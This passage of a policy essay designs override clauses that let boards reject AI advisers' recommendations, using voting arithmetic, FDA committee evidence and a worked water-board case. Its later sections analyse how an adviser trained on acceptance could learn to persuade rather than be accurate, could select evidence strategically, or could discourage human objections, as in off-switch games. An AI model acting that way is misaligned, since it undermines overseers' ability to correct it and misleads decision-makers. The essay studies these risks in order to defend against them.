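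Suppose the adviser that is right 90 times in 100 makes one of its ten errors because of manipulation, and the board still overrides 20 of the 100 recommendations at random. The board has only a one in five chance of catching the manipulation, and its overrides would be worthwhile only if that one recommendation did more than 81 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Some government decisions might meet that condition, but if the board could pick out suspicious advice even moderately well, its overrides would be worthwhile at a much smaller difference in harm.

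Most of the tools were also simple by current standards. The bail tool added up points for facts such as age and past arrests, and the hotline tool displayed a number without an explanation. Neither could justify its output or answer objections. An adviser that writes a fluent justification might persuade a board to accept advice it would otherwise have rejected, whether that advice is good or bad. The older results are a reasonable guide to how people treat a score, but a less certain one for an adviser that answers their objections.

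### Groups that receive AI advice

These studies mostly measured decisions by individuals, so they provide only indirect evidence about cabinets and boards. The hotline study comes closest to measuring a shared decision, because a worker needed a supervisor's agreement to close a labelled case. But it didn't test whether supervisors stopped good overrides or bad ones.

A group's voting rule could matter as much as its members' skill. Suppose an adviser is right 90 times in 100, and a board has five members who judge its recommendations independently. Each member would reject 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 20 per cent of sound ones. A single member deciding alone would reduce accuracy from 90 to 78 per cent. The table shows the results for different numbers of votes required to override.

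| Votes needed to override | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Sound advice rejected (of 90) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 60.5 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 23.6 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 91.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 90.7 |

If overriding the adviser takes a majority vote, a board of five makes slightly better decisions than the adviser, even though each member deciding alone would do worse. If any one member can override, the board does worse than it would by tossing a coin. Requiring four votes works best in this example, but the board then fails to override two-thirds of the wrong recommendations, which would make the rule a poor choice if one of them was manipulative and very harmful.

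Real members don't judge independently. If all five always reached the same view, the board would be right 78 times in 100, the same as each member alone. Having members record their views before they discuss the advice would preserve some independence, though they would still be relying on the same report.

A board might also appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the recommendation whatever she thinks of it. This would help if her arguments drew attention to real errors, but could do considerable damage if they only made members more suspicious of all advice. Suppose each member's chance of rejecting wrong advice rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the chance of rejecting sound advice rose from 20 to 35 per cent. Under a majority vote, the board would catch about nine in ten errors instead of seven, but its accuracy would fall from about 92 to 78 per cent. That trade-off might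 be acceptable for a contract that would bind a city for thirty years, but not for routine decisions.

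## How to write the clause

Most boards and cabinets adopt a recommendation only if a majority supports it, so a majority can refuse one without an override clause. The clause matters most when a few members are suspicious of the advice and the rest are not. Its drafters have to decide what this minority can make the others do, and how much evidence the minority needs first.

### Who may invoke the clause

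Suppose a board has nine members, each with a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a recommendation is manipulative, independently of the others. The chance that at most one member notices is 0.7⁹ + 9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸, or about 20 per cent. A rule that lets any two members reject a recommendation would therefore block about 80 per cent of manipulative ones.

| Members who must agree | Manipulative advice caught | Honest advice flagged by mistake |
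|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 37% |
| 2 | 80% | 7% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.06% |
| 5 (majority) | 10% | 0.003% |

The two-member rule raises many false alarms. If 2 per cent of recommendations are manipulative, the rule would catch 16 of the 20 manipulative ones in every 1,000 but also flag about 70 of the 980 honest ones, so four in five alarms would be false. An alarm is therefore a poor basis for rejecting advice, but it may be good enough for a pause while someone checks. A board that considers 50 major recommendations a year would pause about four times. Requiring three members would cut the false alarms to about 8 in every 1,000 recommendations but miss five more manipulative ones. A body with few staff to do the checks might reasonably prefer the three-member rule.

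It is unrealistic to assume that the nine members react independently, because they have all read the same report. Suppose half of all manipulation is so subtle that a member notices it only 5 per cent of the time, no more often than she suspects honest advice. She notices the other half 55 per cent of the time, so her average is still 30 per cent. The table compares this case with the original one and with one in which all nine members always react alike.

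| Manipulative advice caught by | Independent members | Half of manipulation subtle | Members who always react alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two members | 80% | 53% | 30% |
| A majority | 10% | 31% | 30% |

A board can recover some independence by keeping two members away from the adviser's argument. Until the deadline for requesting a pause, they would see its list of options but not its reasoning. They couldn't detect flattery or a frightening story, but they couldn't be influenced by it either. They might also notice that an obvious option was missing. If each had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a problem even when the manipulation was subtle, the two-member rule would catch 61 per cent of manipulation instead of 53. The drawback is that for a few days these members would know less than their colleagues about a decision they will have to vote on.

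Private requests also help, because a confident chair can talk members out of their doubts if they discuss the advice before anyone objects. Each member could write to the board's clerk, who would keep a single request confidential and announce a pause only if another arrived. A junior member could then act on a suspicion without the risk of being the only one to object publicly. Secrecy makes obstruction easier, though, and ministers and directors are supposed to answer for what they do, so the clerk could publish the names once the board has made its final decision.

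Officials often know better than members what is missing from a report, but letting them halt decisions would give unelected staff considerable power. A milder alternative is to let any official send a concern to all members, and any two members can then adopt it.

Final rejection should require a majority vote after an independent check. Members can vote to reject advice without having noticed a problem themselves, because they all see the same evidence in the checker's report. Suppose the check catches 80 per cent of manipulative advice and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest advice, and the majority follows its result. A board of independent members would then reject 64 per cent of manipulative recommendations and 0.7 per cent of honest ones. Without a check, a majority vote would reject 10 per cent of manipulative recommendations. The chance that the advice is manipulative also rises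 from about 19 per cent after two members have requested a pause to about 65 per cent after the checker has confirmed their suspicion.

### Which grounds count

With a closed list of grounds, complaints stay specific and the checker knows what to look for, but the body could not reject advice for any other reason. The clause should let the body reject advice for reasons outside the list, and use the listed grounds only to decide which duties follow.

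To request a pause, a member could tick on a form a sign she has observed, such as a missing option, an answer that changes with its audience, or a deadline or source that nobody can confirm. The form should also include "other concern", because people can resist manipulation without being able to identify it, as participants did in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study.

When the body makes a rejection final, it should say whether it found manipulation, an error or a value conflict. If it found manipulation, it should have to review earlier decisions that relied on the same adviser's unverified claims. If it found an error, it should have to do this only if the error could have affected other advice. If it found a value conflict, it needs only to state its own weights and rank the options again, and an outside checker would have little to do.

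The list of grounds should also include that the advice answers a different question from the one the body asked. In April 2026 a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 6–3 against approving camizestrant, an experimental breast cancer drug. The FDA had asked whether the drug gave patients a clinically meaningful benefit. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that a former FDA regulator who attended thought members had become fixated on whether patients lived longer, which the trial was not large enough to establish. The members may have had good reason to care about survival, but an agency could depart from their vote on this ground without accusing anyone of manipulation or a mistake.

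### When to give reasons

Members should have to give reasons only for the final decision, when they have the checker's report. They will often sense a problem before they can explain it, so many would say nothing if they had to give reasons before a pause. A body that accepts advice after a pause should give reasons about as long as those for rejecting it, so that members don't accept advice just to avoid paperwork.

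The FDA has the longest record of any public body that may reject expert advice. It asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs, but their votes don't bind it. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed 409 committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency eventually acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88 per cent. The advice may have persuaded the agency, or the experts may have predicted what it would do anyway. Daval and colleagues also mention the possibility that the FDA organises its committees to favour the decision it wants. A board that writes its AI adviser's instructions could likewise word them to favour the decision it wants.

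The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to document the rationale for its final decision after a committee has advised it, but this doesn't guarantee the public a clear account of why the agency disagreed. Citeline's *Advisory Committees* reports that patient groups, companies and other interested parties have urged the FDA to volunteer such explanations. Daval and colleagues write that overruling advisers without adequate justification can damage an agency's reputation. They cite the approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, which led a third of the advisory committee to resign.

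An agency can also avoid explaining a disagreement by not asking for advice. The FDA held 50 advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. More recently, its leaders sought to stop asking committees to review individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The April 2026 meeting that McKenzie describes was the first on a drug in nine months. In 2025 the agency went against 3 of 7 votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, but seven votes are too few to establish a trend. From 2020 through 2025 the agency followed its advisers 84 per cent of the time, according to another Jefferies count in BioSpace's *Moderna’s mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm*.

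Nobody has shown that the wish to avoid explanations caused the decline in meetings. Daval and colleagues suggest that cost and the pandemic may have contributed. They also found that the FDA rarely reconvened a committee before approving a drug the committee had voted against. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets this as a way to protect the agency's reputation, but Daval and colleagues' data show only how rarely the FDA reconvened committees, not why.

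A body can avoid an override clause by not consulting its adviser, and a drafter should close this loophole. The clause can list the decisions on which the body normally consults its adviser and require a short note whenever it doesn't. It shouldn't make consultation compulsory, because a body that already distrusts its adviser has good reason not to ask for its advice.

### What happens during the pause

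A pause needs a fixed length. If it is too short, the checker can do little more than read the report again. If it is open-ended, two members can defeat a proposal by delaying it until the money runs out or the season ends. Ten working days, with one extension by majority vote, would suit most boards. A cabinet in an emergency might allow 24 hours.

The clause must also specify what happens if the check isn't finished in time. A slow check would benefit the recommendation's supporters if the recommendation then took effect automatically, and its opponents if it lapsed. The fairest rule is to put the recommendation to an ordinary vote and tell members which questions the checker has not answered.

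During the pause, the body should be able to take reversible steps, such as closing one lane of a damaged bridge. Staff should propose these steps, because an adviser under suspicion could use them to get part of what it recommended. If waiting would do more harm than either accepting or rejecting the advice, a majority should also be able to skip the check and decide on the evidence it has.

### Who checks, and how many second opinions

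Many existing rules are vague about what a human check involves. Green found that 7 of the 41 policies he studied called for "meaningful" human input and that none defined it. A clause can instead list the checker's tasks. She should look for feasible options the adviser left out, trace the sources of the claims the recommendation depends on, confirm any deadline, and ask the adviser the same question with a different description of the body. She should not say which option she would choose.

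The body's own staff know the background and can start at once, but the chair may control their careers, and they may have helped prepare the advice. An outside specialist is more independent but slower and more expensive. A public audit office could keep a list of specialists, so that neither the chair nor the members who requested the pause can pick a sympathetic one.

Another AI system is the quickest source of a second opinion. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use advice from several AIs at once. The 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 predictions about whether people earned more than $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or whether speed-daters would want to meet a partner again. They gave a first answer, saw advice with short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then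 gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, and the participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time.

Participants were more accurate with advice from three AIs than with advice from one in two of the three tasks. Their final accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent for income and from 64 to 68 per cent for dating, with no significant change for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. But the researchers had trained all the AIs on the same data, so their errors probably overlapped, and participants didn't always follow the majority.

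Agreement among the AIs had a strong effect. The table covers cases where participants were right at first and most of the three AIs were wrong.

| Task | Kept the right answer when all three AIs disagreed with them | Kept it when one AI took their side |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A dissenting AI also made participants less willing to accept good advice. When they were wrong and the majority of AIs was right, the share who switched fell from 90 to 46 per cent in the income task, with smaller falls in the other tasks. So dissent made people more independent, but not clearly more accurate in cases where they had first disagreed with the AIs. When five AIs split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy, and some participants said the disagreement confused them.

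These AIs made honest mistakes, and each participant decided alone in a short online task, so the study doesn't show how a board would respond to several advisers when one is manipulative. It does give a board reason to be wary when its advisers all agree. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can copy an AI many times to create an "artificial majority". If a supplier offers a board five assistants built on one model, the board should count them as one opinion. In a separate test, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone made no measurable difference to accuracy or reliance, so a clause probably doesn't need to cover such features.

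For most decisions, one human checker and one AI system from a different developer would be enough. The second system should answer the body's original question without seeing the first adviser's report, because it might otherwise accept the report's list of options. If the two systems disagree, the checker should set out their reasons side by side and say what evidence could settle the dispute, instead of counting votes.

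### Recording views and limiting the advice

A member can tell how much the adviser has changed her view only if she wrote that view down beforehand. A short note would be enough if it gave her preferred option, the alternatives she considered and how she weighs the body's aims. The checker could also compare the adviser's options with those in the members' notes.

The main argument against having members record a view first is that people like to defend what they have written, so they may reject good advice. Recording a view also takes time, and busy members may copy one another's notes. There is little evidence about how these effects balance. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's study recorded an answer first, so there was no comparison group, but participants still abandoned many correct answers when the AIs agreed with one another. Recording a view is evidently not enough protection on its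 own. It is best reserved for major decisions, and members should be free to change their minds afterwards.

Some experimental evidence supports limiting the speed and length of an AI's advice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached debaters matched an AI's persuasiveness only when it both replied more slowly and wrote shorter messages, so a cautious drafter would limit both. The adviser could send members a summary of no more than 800 words at least five working days before the vote. Members would put follow-up questions through the clerk rather than question the system privately, and the clerk would circulate the answers to everyone.

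A strict word limit could make advice worse. An adviser limited to 800 words could use the limit to justify leaving out an option, and a complex project may need a long analysis. The limit should therefore apply only to what members read before they vote, and the list of options shouldn't count towards it. Staff should receive the full analysis.

### What to log and whom to protect

A useful log covers acceptances as well as overrides, because otherwise nobody could discover that the board had stopped disagreeing with the adviser. For each major decision, the clerk should keep the question, the adviser's instructions and version, its full output, members' first views, any requests for a pause, the checker's report and the votes. The instructions are needed to discover whether an official had told the adviser to favour one option.

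Much of this information may belong to the supplier, so the body has to secure access to it in the contract. Punzi and colleagues note that some models are closed because of corporate secrecy, and that even openly available models can be technically hard to understand. A log will record what the adviser wrote and the instructions it was given, but the reason for the advice may still not be clear.

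Detailed logs can discourage candour. A minister who knows that journalists will read her first view may write something safe. Delaying publication by a year would protect her while the decision is still sensitive, and an auditor could have access to the logs throughout.

The clause should protect members who request or oppose a pause and officials who supply evidence, whether they follow the advice or reject it. None of them should lose a post, a committee seat or a good appraisal for doing so. Members would still answer to voters or shareholders for the decision itself. People must also know that the right to override exists. The Right to Override Act, the bill before the U.S. Senate, would require employers to tell health care professionals that they can override a system, and to train them in how and when to do so and where the system may be biased. New board members could receive the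 same training, with some practice on old recommendations.

### Reviewing overrides later

An annual review should examine every rejection and a random sample of acceptances. The reviewer should come from outside the body and judge each decision by what members could have known at the time. Reviewing only the rejections would reveal where the body was wrong to reject advice, but not where it should have rejected advice and didn't.

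The share of advice that a body appears to have rejected depends on when the decisions are counted. One year after the FDA's committees had voted against 66 new drugs, the agency had approved 8 of them. Daval and colleagues found that by November 2022 it had approved 20 of the 60 that had not won a later vote. The median time from a negative vote to approval was 700 days, long enough for new evidence to appear, so many of these approvals were probably not rejections of the advice in the ordinary sense. An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, covered 2008 to 2015 and found that 22 per cent of final actions departed from the committees' advice, three-quarters of them because the FDA was more restrictive. A body should record separately whether it rejected advice at the time and whether it changed its decision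 later.

Canada's notwithstanding clause is a model for overrides that expire. Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets Parliament or a provincial legislature pass a law that operates despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of expression and equality. The law must expressly declare that it does so. The declaration expires after at most five years, but the legislature can renew it. No legislature can normally sit longer than five years, so voters have a say before each renewal.

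Quebec invoked the clause in 2019 for a law that bans some public employees, including teachers and police officers, from wearing religious symbols at work, and renewed the declaration in 2024. Ontario invoked it in a November 2022 law to stop a strike by education workers, but unions threatened wider strikes and the province repealed the law within two weeks. Alberta used the clause in October 2025 to end a teachers' strike.

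Expiry guarantees another vote, but a government that still has its majority can renew the override, as Quebec's did. Public opposition ended Ontario's override much faster than the five-year limit would have. The Canadian clause also shows that overrides can become routine when they need no reasons. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a declaration only had to meet requirements of form, and it largely accepted Quebec's practice of adding one standard declaration to all its laws.

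The comparison has limits. The notwithstanding clause sets aside people's rights, and an AI adviser has none, so there is less reason to make overriding it difficult. Expiry also makes no sense for a single decision such as building a hospital, which the board can't undo by letting the override lapse. It is useful for standing overrides, such as a board's decision to ignore its adviser's cost forecasts until the supplier fixes them. That decision should lapse after a year unless the board renews it with reasons. Otherwise the board might go on discarding forecasts long after they became accurate. The clause should also forbid blanket declarations that the board rejects all future advice on a subject, since a board that wants this should openly stop using the adviser for that subject.

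### When a faction alleges manipulation

A rule that lets two members force a pause can also help them obstruct decisions. Suppose an adviser correctly warns that a pension fund will run short of money. Members who promised higher pensions could allege manipulation, hoping to delay the warning until after an election or to have the whole report thrown out.

The body can't respond by punishing false alarms, because honest members will raise many of them. It could instead set a limit of three failed pauses a year for each member, after which a member's request would count only if two other members joined it. This limit would rarely affect an honest member. With the chances used above, on a board that considers 50 major recommendations a year, she would join slightly less than one failed pause a year, and more than three in only about one year in a hundred. Two obstructive members could force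 only three failed pauses a year by themselves, but any three members acting together could still force a pause after reaching the limit.

Under this limit, an adviser's most alert critics could use up their allowance on several reports that looked suspicious but turned out to be sound. The higher threshold is better than a ban because those members can still act when others share their concern.

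The strongest protection against burying a finding is to separate it from the recommendation. If the checker confirms the pension shortfall from the fund's own accounts, the finding should stay in the record and in the papers for the final vote, even if the adviser presented it manipulatively. The board can discard the adviser's ranking of the remedies and still acknowledge the shortfall. Publishing the checker's report also makes a false allegation of manipulation less attractive, because the report draws attention to the finding.

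### A model clause

This version is for a nine-member board. A decision is "major" if it would cost more than a set amount or the board could not reverse it within a year.

1. The board may reject any advice, for any reason, without the consent of the adviser, its maker or its operator. Nothing below limits this right.
2. Before a major decision, each member records her preferred option, the alternatives and her priorities. If the board chooses not to consult the adviser, the clerk records why.
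3. The adviser's summary must not exceed 800 words, apart from its list of options, and must reach members five working days before the vote. The clerk picks two members by lot, who see only the list of options for the first three days.
4. Within those three days, any two members may pause the decision by writing privately to the clerk. They must name a concern but need not prove it.
5. A pause lasts up to ten working days, and a majority may extend it once. The board may take reversible steps in the meantime. Advice never takes effect because time has run out.
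6. A checker from the audit office's list looks for missing options, traces key claims and deadlines, and tests whether the advice changes with its audience. She may consult an AI system from another developer, which must not see the original advice. A majority may skip the check if waiting would do more harm than deciding.
7. The board then decides by majority whether to reject the advice. If it finds manipulation, it gives no weight to anything that the checker or staff could not verify, and reviews earlier decisions that relied on similar claims. Verified findings remain in its papers.
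8. After a pause, the board gives written reasons whether it accepts or rejects the advice.
9. The clerk logs the adviser's instructions and output, the members' first views, the requests, the check and the votes. Nobody may penalise a member or official for her part in the process.
10. A member who has joined three pauses in a year in which the checker found nothing needs two others to join her next request.
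11. An outside reviewer examines all rejections and a sample of acceptances each year. A standing decision to disregard one type of advice lapses after a year unless the board renews it with reasons.

### The clause applied to a water board

Suppose a regional water board's AI adviser forecasts a shortage of 20 million litres a day by 2035 and recommends a 25-year contract for a coastal desalination plant. In its report, the adviser lists two alternatives, a reservoir and a pipeline, and warns that the builder's price expires in eight days.

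Before the advice arrives, the nine members record their views. Three list repairing leaking pipes as an option. One of the three is among the two members who at first see only the adviser's options. She notices that leak repair is missing and writes to the clerk. A colleague who has read the full summary doubts the deadline and writes separately. Neither knows about the other's request until the clerk announces the pause.

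Members think that signing the contract on manipulative advice would cost about four times as much as wrongly rejecting good advice, so they would reject the advice if the chance of manipulation were above 20 per cent. If the earlier chances apply here, two requests imply a 19 per cent chance. That is slightly too low to reject the advice, but a check is clearly worthwhile. In the meantime, staff ask the builder to hold its price, and the board starts a leak survey, which it can stop at any time.

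The checker, a retired water engineer, confirms the forecast from the board's own meter readings. The builder's letter does give a deadline, but it also offers an extension that the adviser left out. The checker estimates that repairs could save 12 million litres a day for much less than the plant would cost. An AI system from another developer, shown only the original question, also recommends starting with repairs. The log shows that the board's planning office had instructed the adviser to compare "new sources of supply", which partly explains the omission.

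The planning office may have chosen those words carelessly, but the board can find advice manipulative without proving intent. Leaving out the repairs and the extension favoured the plant and gave members a less accurate view of their choice. They vote six to three to reject the recommendation.

Two members from the town where the plant would stand then ask the board to throw out the forecast as well. The forecast stays under the seventh article because the checker has verified it. The board still has to find 20 million litres a day, and repairs would provide only 12 million. It approves the repairs and asks for bids for a smaller plant, which might still go to the same town. It publishes its reasons, has the instructions rewritten and reviews two earlier decisions for which the adviser made recommendations under the old wording.

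A year later the outside reviewer finds that the repairs are on course to save 9 million litres a day, not 12 million. The engineer's estimate was the best available when the board voted, so the reviewer doesn't count the rejection as a false override. The board now needs a larger plant than it had planned, and it gives the adviser the new figures.

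## When the adviser anticipates the clause or outstrips the body

The model clause treats the adviser's behaviour as fixed, but developers can train an adviser on how bodies respond to its advice, and the clause then helps shape that advice. The clause also depends on people being able to check what the adviser tells them, which will get harder if AI systems improve faster than the people who consult them.

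### Rewarding accepted advice

Suppose a supplier trains its adviser with a reward each time a client accepts a recommendation. The adviser can earn more reward by being right more often, since clients should accept good advice more often than bad, or by being more convincing whether or not it is right. Which works better depends on how well clients can tell good advice from bad.

If the adviser is correct in a share *a* of cases, and a client accepts a share *s* of correct recommendations and a share *t* of wrong ones, the acceptance rate is *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *t*. The table starts with an adviser that is correct in 90 per cent of cases and a client who accepts 80 per cent of correct recommendations and 40 per cent of wrong ones.

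| Change | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The adviser makes half as many errors | 78% |
| More convincing wording halves the client's rejections of both kinds | 88% |

Better wording raises reward six times as much as better advice does. If the client accepted sound and wrong advice equally often, greater accuracy would not raise reward. This can happen without anyone at the supplier intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward.

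Rost cites formal work showing that a sufficiently capable system can exploit a reward that only stands in for what its designers want. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average approval to conversations that could distort their judgement, so approval can reward the wrong behaviour. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, adds a commercial motive, since people may come to trust such systems and defer to them, and companies that fund them through advertising could sell influence over the systems' biases. None of this work measures an adviser trained on the votes of boards or cabinets, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

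An override clause could make the problem worse, because a supplier could use the log of members' first views, pause requests and votes to train its adviser to avoid objections. The contract should therefore forbid this use and require the supplier to train the adviser on whether its forecasts came true. Such training is slower, because some forecasts take years to test.

### The prosecutor and the judge

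An adviser can win acceptance without misreporting anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report the full outcome. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

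The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge then knows that a defendant with this result has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. She loses nothing on average by convicting, and by assumption she convicts.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Right verdicts per 100 |
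|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 |
| One that reveals the truth every time | 30 | 100 |

The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100 with or without the prosecutor's investigation. With it, she convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but knowing this doesn't help her.

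A right to reject the evidence doesn't help the judge either, because she already has one. She chooses to convict each time because the prosecutor has made the evidence just strong enough that she has no reason to refuse. An AI adviser that favours new bridges could do the same to a council by choosing which inspections to commission. The working test for manipulation would probably miss this, because the plain version of the adviser's report would contain the same evidence. A checker should also ask which inspections the adviser could have commissioned but didn't.

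The judge can do better by committing herself to a stricter standard before the prosecutor chooses his investigation. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 80 per cent likely, his best investigation leads to 37.5 convictions per 100 defendants, 30 of them of guilty people, and her verdicts are right 92.5 per cent of the time. The commitment has to be firm, because if the prosecutor expects her to relax the standard at the trial, he can go back to weaker evidence. A council has the same reason to write a standard of evidence into its clause instead of leaving it to members on the day of the vote.

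This remedy depends on what the adviser can find out. In the model, the prosecutor can design any investigation he likes, but there may be no inspection that can show with 80 per cent confidence that a bridge needs replacing. A council that kept to its standard would then reject sound advice. The council could instead choose the inspections itself, as long as its staff know which ones matter.

### An adviser with a reason to accept correction

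Developers could also try to build an adviser that does better when people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to serve a human but is unsure what she wants. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

In one version of the game, the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that its plan will gain her 10 points and a 20 per cent chance that it will lose her 20 points. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the robot waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. The last column shows what waiting is worth if she makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time.

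| Robot's confidence in its plan | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot's goal if the human never errs, and it is better whenever the robot has any doubt. If the human sometimes errs, waiting is only slightly better when the robot is 80 per cent confident and clearly worse when it is 95 per cent confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so giving him an off switch would be irresponsible.

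They also derive a general formula for the robot's incentive to wait when its estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

incentive to wait = *σ*² × *D* − |*μ*| × *C*

*C* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and *D* measures how much more likely she is to allow the plan as it gets better. The first term is the value her interventions add because they aren't random, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were random.

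If a body overrides at random, *D* is zero, and the robot gains nothing by waiting, no matter how uncertain it is. Nearly 70 per cent of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied chose their overrides no better than chance. Better overrides would therefore improve a body's decisions and give an adviser of this kind a reason to allow them.

Unlike the machines in the game, an adviser can't act, but it has a comparable choice between setting out its doubts and presenting a plan in a way that discourages objections. If it is nearly certain what the council needs and expects members to judge badly, it can better serve their interests, as it estimates them, by discouraging objections.

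*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a machine that learns a person's preferences from what she communicates. The machine never disables its switch if she is fully rational. When her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch in place only if it is uncertain, and even uncertainty may not be enough.

Developers can't simply make the adviser as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, usefulness fell more steeply when the robot had more options. The balance is therefore probably harder to strike for an adviser that ranks forty hospital sites than for one that compares two.

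When a body states its weights in advance, false claims of value conflict are easier to expose. The result also makes this riskier, because an adviser that knows the weights is more certain of the body's aims. The body could describe its weights as provisional. Some uncertainty will usually remain anyway, since members may know facts that the adviser lacks.

The model covers a single decision and treats the human's choice as the machine's only source of information about her aims. A machine with other sources may have less reason to wait for her decision. The model also assumes the machine is trying to serve her, so its results don't cover an adviser that is rewarded when people accept its advice.

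### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to remove the incentive to manipulate altogether. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. A random mechanism hides a small share of its answers from everyone, and an automated system rewards the oracle for their accuracy once the real outcome is known. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with no reward before people read the answer.

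The oracle is rewarded only for answers that stay hidden, so an answer's effect on its readers never changes the reward. If *F* is the quantity asked about and *o* is the answer, the reward for a hidden answer could be −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle's best answer to every question is then the average value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by mapping what the reward depends on. The actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing it.

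Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit. A company that would have made 6 with no published prediction made 7.8 once investors read a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict unpublished cases almost perfectly, but its predictions for published cases stayed wrong.

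This kind of error is desirable in a warning. A water board that asks about a shortage wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be self-negating.

This limits the oracle to questions whose answers a machine can later score. It can forecast next year's water demand, because meters will record the actual demand. It can predict whether a treatment will work only if people go on to test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is hidden. It can't advise on whether to build a plant, because no instrument measures the right answer. A forecast about 2035 couldn't be scored until 2035.

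The board also has to do without the hidden answers. It can't replace them by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A board that asked 50 questions a year and hid one answer in 50 would produce only about one scored answer a year, so the supplier would need to train the system on many other questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which answers go unread only inside the system's planning model, so the board might not have to withhold real ones.

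Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. A board's staff could draw up five options and let the adviser pick one, so it couldn't use flattery or a frightening story to sway the board. But if staff had left leak repairs off the list, the adviser couldn't suggest them. For questions with no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. A water board could compare two small repair schemes this way, but not two desalination plants, because it wouldn't build both.

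Both designs start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from its restrictions. It argues that such an oracle would manipulate its users but doesn't test whether any existing system does.

### A draft standard for advisers

Developers can also write down how an adviser should behave and train it to comply. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text for the documents AI companies use to set out how their models should behave. Under this text, the AI should advise, not decide. It should point out options the user has missed and, when the stakes are unusually high, ask whether she should decide quickly, alone or with the information she has.

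The draft also covers disagreements about values. In one example, a US senator wants health bills that can pass and will be popular in her state, and her aide asks the AI which ones to prioritise. The AI should answer that question, then separately mention that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously even though it doesn't meet those criteria. If the AI disagrees with a user, it should say so once, give its reason, and then help anyway, unless helping would be harmful.

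An adviser that behaved like this would do much of the checker's work, such as listing the lorry ban and questioning its own deadline. It would also make value conflicts easier to recognise by declaring which considerations were its own.

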